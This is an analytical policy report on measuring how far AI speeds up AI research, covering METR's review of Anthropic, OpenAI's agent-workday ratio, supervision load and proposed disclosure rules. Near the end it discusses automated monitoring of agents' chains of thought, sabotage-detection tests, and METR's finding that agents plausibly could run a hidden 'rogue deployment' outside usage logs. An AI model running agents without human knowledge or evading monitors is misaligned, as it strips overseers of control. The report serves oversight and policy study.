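The 80% figure is a judgment that METR called substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Some employees estimated speed-ups as high as twelvefold in informal Slack polls, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. METR was confident, however, that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

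METR judged that AI could not yet produce major advances in the core of model training without people, though researchers saw early hints that it soon might. So most of the gain probably came from people working with AI.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks. The stated purpose was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would not necessarily settle the question.

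The best alternative explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 was the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning of reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, as Anthropic's did in late 2025, and neither company's trend has sped up a second time. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 change, since the agents of that time were too weak.

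Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause, which supports part of this argument. The explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers. If OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, the industry's earlier pace was faster, so the increase since then looks smaller.

METR's answer is partly compatible with this. It thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to the pace in October 2026. A new training method could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it. METR's reasons for its view are redacted, so outside readers can't evaluate them.

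The shape of the trend is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. The Mythos models are a larger family than the Opus models before them. A company can't introduce a larger family every few months, so a jump matters less for future progress than a steeper slope. But dprkay agrees that METR has ruled out a jump with no increase in slope.

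### What Anthropic reported in August

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report described growing uncertainty about the risks and early signs that AI was accelerating research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the report contained data showing the capabilities of Anthropic's models growing faster than linearly.

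The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

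METR was right about the wording. The uncertainty is at least several tenths, so nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The public sentence was compatible with a factor of 1.3, and a reader would not have guessed from it that Anthropic's central estimate was almost 2.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

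In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was estimating this speedup.

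By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. That seems plausible, but METR's number doesn't show this, because its comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's models improved faster than average for part of that period, the current pace could be less than twice the rate in the policy.

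### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which produced the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Given the date, the estimate almost certainly comes from METR's work on Anthropic, published five days earlier.

All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

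The inference is that AI which already speeds up research will help produce better AI, which will then speed up research further. How soon this produces much better AI depends heavily on the current speedup factor. Even without further acceleration, three years of progress at the old pace would take 2.3 years at a factor of 1.3, 1.5 years at a factor of 2 and one year at a factor of 3. METR considered the whole range from 1.3 to 3 plausible, so a forecast that relies on its estimate should be at least as uncertain.

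Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on benchmarks greatly overstates progress on real work. Naam used models' ECI scores to predict the length of task they should complete 80% of the time. The predicted lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed for the same models on its researchers' own tasks, and 41 times those Google observed. The task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too high in both cases.

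Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. This is believable, since extending the curve through the unassisted success rates that OpenAI reported for October gives about 16 minutes. But those rates leave out tasks that agents finished with a little help, work that can still save a researcher most of a day. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of fully automated research than against METR's finding that people are making faster progress with AI.

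Naam also finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. OpenAI's ratio rose from around 1 to 5.7 over the same months. Agents were running for several times as long, but their reliability on real research tasks improved less than benchmark trends would suggest. The analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it can't show whether Anthropic's agents had improved more.

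### The size of the effects compared with the ratio

The table lists the main results next to the ratio.

| Measure | Company | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workday ratio | OpenAI | Agents to people, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 |
| Agent-workday ratio | OpenAI | Agents to people, October 2026 | 5.7 |
| Experiments per active experimenter | OpenAI | August 2026 with every month since January 2025 | Highest on record |
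| Rate at which pretraining loss falls | OpenAI | Since early 2026 with 2022–2025 | About 7 times |
| Growth of AECI scores | Anthropic | Since October 2025 with the earlier trend | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Progress on well-specified tasks | Anthropic | October 2026 with March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The ratio would be 0 with no agents, while an acceleration of 1 means no change. If agent-workdays and human workdays are worth the same, the ratios of 3.1 and 5.7 mean 4.1 and 6.7 times the labor of the humans alone, because the human workday is added to each ratio.

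Both numbers are far above 1.9. If OpenAI's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, its total labor would have grown two to three and a half times as much as its pace of progress. One would expect a gap of about that size, given failed tasks, duplicated work and the limited supply of processors.

This comparison combines data from two companies, so it can't establish how much progress an agent-workday produces. The ratio is for OpenAI, while METR's 1.9 is for Anthropic, which may use different models, divide work differently between people and agents, and have a different amount of computing power per researcher. The pretraining data also come from OpenAI, but loss on one kind of text doesn't measure overall progress.

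No published study links the agent-workday ratio to the pace of progress at any company. Plotting OpenAI's monthly ratio against its capability index would not be enough to show an effect, because computing power and the quality of its models were rising over the same months. Comparing teams would be more informative. If teams that began using many agents early improved their part of the model sooner than teams with similar computing power and equally experienced staff, that would be some evidence of an effect. The effect of October's ratio of 5.7 still could not be measured until the models that benefit from that month's research appear, which for many of them will probably not be until 2027.

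## Using the ratio for public reporting and oversight

A company can calculate its agent-workday ratio within weeks, so governments that want to follow AI's role in research don't have to wait for the models of 2027. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", but it did not propose the ratio or any other number as the required measure.

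### OpenAI's case for mandatory tracking

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint released in June for a federal law, calls for developers to publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks and track progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). Developers would also share measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. CAISI would develop methods for measuring RSI and certify outside assessors, who would periodically check the companies' numbers.

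OpenAI argues that policymakers can't see how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that tests tied to a model's release may not reveal it. Laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so research can speed up considerably before any release triggers a test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the same gap and points out that recent serious incidents involved models not yet released.

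OpenAI also expects a lack of shared measurements to intensify competition, presumably because each developer would assume the worst about its rivals. But publishing the ratio could also intensify competition, because a laboratory that sees a competitor's ratio rise from 3.1 to 5.7 in two months may well decide to run more agents itself.

The blueprint names no metric and lets companies redact trade secrets and proprietary information, so a few paragraphs of prose might satisfy the tracking requirement. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would be a bad trade if the federal law turned out weak. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the obligations OpenAI lists must be met in sequence and have prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state. This is certainly true of tracking, because nobody can check a company's ratio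 against a standard until CAISI has the staff to write one.

Some observers distrust OpenAI's motives. When the company called for a stricter AI law in California in August, Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. For the ratio, this worry seems small. Counting agent-hours costs little, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, proposes that federal safety requirements apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. (Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.)

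### What the ratio offers a regulator

To calculate the ratio, a company needs only a count of working days and the start and end times of agent sessions, which it probably stores already. It could publish the result every month. Frequent updates matter because the ratio changes quickly. If it kept doubling every ten weeks, roughly as it did between August and October, it would grow more than thirtyfold between annual reports.

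The ratio also reveals little about a company's methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates a breakdown of computing power by activity as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn what resources a company has and how productively it uses them. An agent-workday ratio divides agent time by staff time without disclosing the headcount or the total agent time. Even if outsiders estimated the headcount from LinkedIn and calculated the total agent time, they would not learn which models the agents ran on or what they were trying to do.

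The ratio has a serious weakness as a warning of faster progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that if a single human activity, such as setting the direction, is the last bottleneck, automating it could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the metrics. An agent might spend only a few minutes a day choosing between research directions, which would be hard to notice in a total of 24.8 hours.

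### Agent-hours per supervisor

The ratio can also serve as a rough measure of how much agent activity each person is responsible for. At August's ratio of 3.1, a researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday watching agents one at a time would see at most 32% of the agents' running time. At the October average of 5.7, or 45.6 agent-hours per workday, the limit was about 18%. A researcher who set aside two hours a day for review would have just under five minutes per agent-hour in August and a little over two and a half in October.

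Heavy users have even less time to account for each hour of agent work. On one day in June, the OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 agent-hours to account for, which left less than seven minutes for each agent-hour, even with no other work to do.

People don't have to watch agents live, and the time needed to check their work varies widely. An agent may produce half a page of notes from ten hours of monitoring, or more code in an hour of continuous work than a person can read carefully in that time. A count of lines changed or experiments reported would measure the reading load better than running time does.

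*Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. The ratio gives information about only one part of the need, the volume of activity, and none about the oversight that research gets. The need also rises if agents make more mistakes, misbehave more often or take part in more important decisions.

There is some evidence that people are already checking less. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The comment rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Few comments could also mean the code was good. But the paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and another OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to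 have one copy of Astra read the output of another.

Automated monitoring is the most important thing the ratio leaves out. According to Lehane, OpenAI monitors the full record of what Astra does, including its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Software can check all 24.8 hours, so people need to review only what it flags. If a researcher's agents run 40 sessions a day and the monitor flags one in a hundred, someone has to examine two sessions a week. That is manageable even at a much higher ratio, provided the monitor catches what matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes a metric that would test this: how often the company's oversight detects sabotage when an AI system is told to sabotage research in a controlled setting.

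Some agents might also go uncounted. In its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. If such agents stayed out of the usage logs, the ratio would exclude the activity that most needs supervision.

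Running time also doesn't reflect the stakes of the work. An hour spent formatting charts adds as much to the ratio as an hour spent deciding whether to stop a large training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes another metric that would help, a list of the actions agents may take without approval. A ratio of 3.1 is much less worrying if a person has to approve every large training run than if agents can launch them alone.

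Bodkin and colleagues object that none of the metrics published by OpenAI or Anthropic measures whether staff understand the work they approve. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and the people responsible explain it without AI help. If nobody can explain a key aspect, work on that piece stops until someone can. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything. The ratio could help auditors decide where to look first, since a team with 20 agent-workdays per person is more likely to have stopped understanding its work than a team with one.

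### Comparability and gaming

Suppose two companies have identical logs, in which 40% of agent runtime is waiting and subagents account for half of the rest. One company counts everything and reports a ratio of 3.1. The other leaves out waiting time and subagents and reports 0.93. Neither figure is false, but if the companies publish as little about their counting as OpenAI has, a reader will conclude that the first uses agents more than three times as much as the second.

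Companies have reasons to make the ratio look higher or lower. A high ratio is good advertising for a company that sells agents, and Friar used the 3.1 figure that way. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors are also part of the audience. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, which would give them a reason to prefer a low ratio.

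Raising the ratio would be easy. If every researcher kept one idle agent that checked a file every 20 minutes, that agent would count as running around the clock under the 30-minute rule in OpenAI's Codex study, which would nearly double a ratio of 3.1. Duplicated work is harder to police, because giving the same problem to three agents and keeping the best answer triples the runtime but can also be a sensible way to get a better one.

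The ratio is also easy to lower. If a law imposed extra duties on any company with a ratio above 10, a company with 1,000 people in its research organization and a ratio of 12 could lower it to 9.2 by moving in 300 support staff who run no agents. A fixed threshold would also favor companies with fast models, whose agents finish the same work in fewer hours. Bodkin and colleagues criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for not proposing levels at which their metrics would trigger limits. That criticism is fair for the metrics as a whole, but the ratio would be a poor trigger.

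### Published proposals for metrics

None of the main published proposals includes a ratio of agent runtime to human working time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from March 2026, is the most detailed, with 14 metrics ranging from benchmark results and staff surveys to records of sabotage by AI systems. The closest to the ratio are these four:

- the number of researchers and the distribution of their performance
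- the division of computing power among training, experiments, internal use of agents and service to customers
- computing costs as a share of research spending
- the way researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output

The first two metrics contain much of the information about people and agents that the ratio combines. Computing power is harder to inflate with idle agents than running time is, because an agent that mostly waits uses little of it. Comparing internal use with service to customers also helps to separate automation from ordinary company growth. The fourth metric would measure supervision better than the ratio does, because it would count the hours people spend checking.

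For sensitive metrics, the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. An average would be a poor way to publish the ratio because it can hide an outlier. If three companies were at 1 and a fourth at 9, the public would see only the average of 3.

Earlier proposals were less specific. In March 2025, METR recommended measuring how automated research is inside the leading American developers, in its comments on the US government's AI action plan. A month later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposed safeguards for when agents "significantly automate or accelerate AI development", including tools to detect agents that misuse computing power and rapid disclosure of certain dangers to the developer's home government. The paper sets no number for "significantly", and using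 a runtime ratio to set one would raise the same problems as other thresholds.

### What a comparable figure would have to disclose

A company would need to publish roughly the following for outsiders to compare its ratio with another company's or with its own from a year earlier.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Sessions | Which tools and scripts count, when a session starts and ends, how long a gap may last before the clock stops, and what share of usage the logs cover |
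| Waiting time | Runtime divided into active work, waiting for a program or experiment, and waiting for a person |
| Subagents | The ratio with and without them |
| Human workdays | Whose work counts, whether the company counts hours or days, and how it treats leave and weekends |
| Distribution | Agent-workdays per person at the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles, with separate figures for researchers, engineers and support staff |
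| Success rates | Results with and without human help, by length and type of task, with the share of unclear outcomes and the error rate of any automated grader |
| Changes | Every change to these rules, with earlier ratios recalculated |

A company could report several versions of the ratio, say 5.7 in total, 3.4 without waiting time, and 1.7 without waiting time or subagents. Readers comparing it with another company could use whichever version counted agent-workdays the same way as the other company's.

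Success rates need to be broken down by type of work, because an average would hide the contrast between monitoring and core software engineering in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The distribution of agent-workdays across staff also matters for supervision. An average of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday could mean about three for everyone, or 31 for a tenth of the staff and none for the rest, and the second case is much harder to supervise.

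Publishing the percentiles by kind of job would give competitors some information about how a laboratory works, so companies would probably resist that part most. If they refused, an outside assessor could see the breakdown and publish only whether a few people account for most of the total.

Companies can still interpret written rules differently. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing sample session logs and having each company run its counting software on them. If one company's software counts 100 agent-hours in the sample and another's counts 60, readers would know how much of the difference between their ratios comes from the counting. This would work even if the companies never agreed on a definition, but the sample would have to resemble real research sessions.

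### What outside assessors could verify

Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's headcount and computing budget from public sources, but they can't estimate agent runtime without seeing the company's logs. An assessor inside the company could take the raw records for a random week and recalculate the ratio. The servers that run the models keep their own records, which the assessor could check for sessions missing from the logs. The assessor could also check the count of human workdays against payroll and leave records. Reading a random sample of sessions would show how many agents were idle or repeating each other's work, and whether the automated grader had judged success correctly.

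Companies have already given assessors access to this kind of data. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's team at Anthropic reviewed internal figures on headcount and AI usage, the two inputs the ratio needs. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR also had nonpublic information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use their models internally. An assessor with access to all four companies' data could apply the same counting rule to each, which would solve most of the problem of comparing their ratios.

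Existing standards for assessors differ in whether they would give enough access to verify the ratio. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum described by Bodkin and colleagues, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation. It does not require access to the development process or the staff. A stricter scheme by Brundage and colleagues has four levels of assurance, and from the second level up, auditors get deep access for months and can interview employees. Verifying a ratio would require access close to that, because someone has to explain what the log entries mean and which tools the logs leave out.

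Redaction is less of an obstacle for the ratio than for most evidence, because an assessor could confirm that a company's ratio was accurate to within 5% without revealing anything about its research. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even full access to the logs would not settle the harder question of whether the agents' hours were useful.

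US law does not require this reporting. OpenAI promised in September to keep reporting "even without such a requirement", and Congress had not passed a federal framework by then. California's SB 53 requires large developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes the law's most relevant provision, which requires these developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company can do that without counting agent-hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI groups with SB 53 as models for a federal law, don't prescribe a measure of research automation either.

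The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training, which is a different quantity from agent runtime. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that were then awaiting the governor's signature. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Neither bill would require companies to measure how long their agents run.
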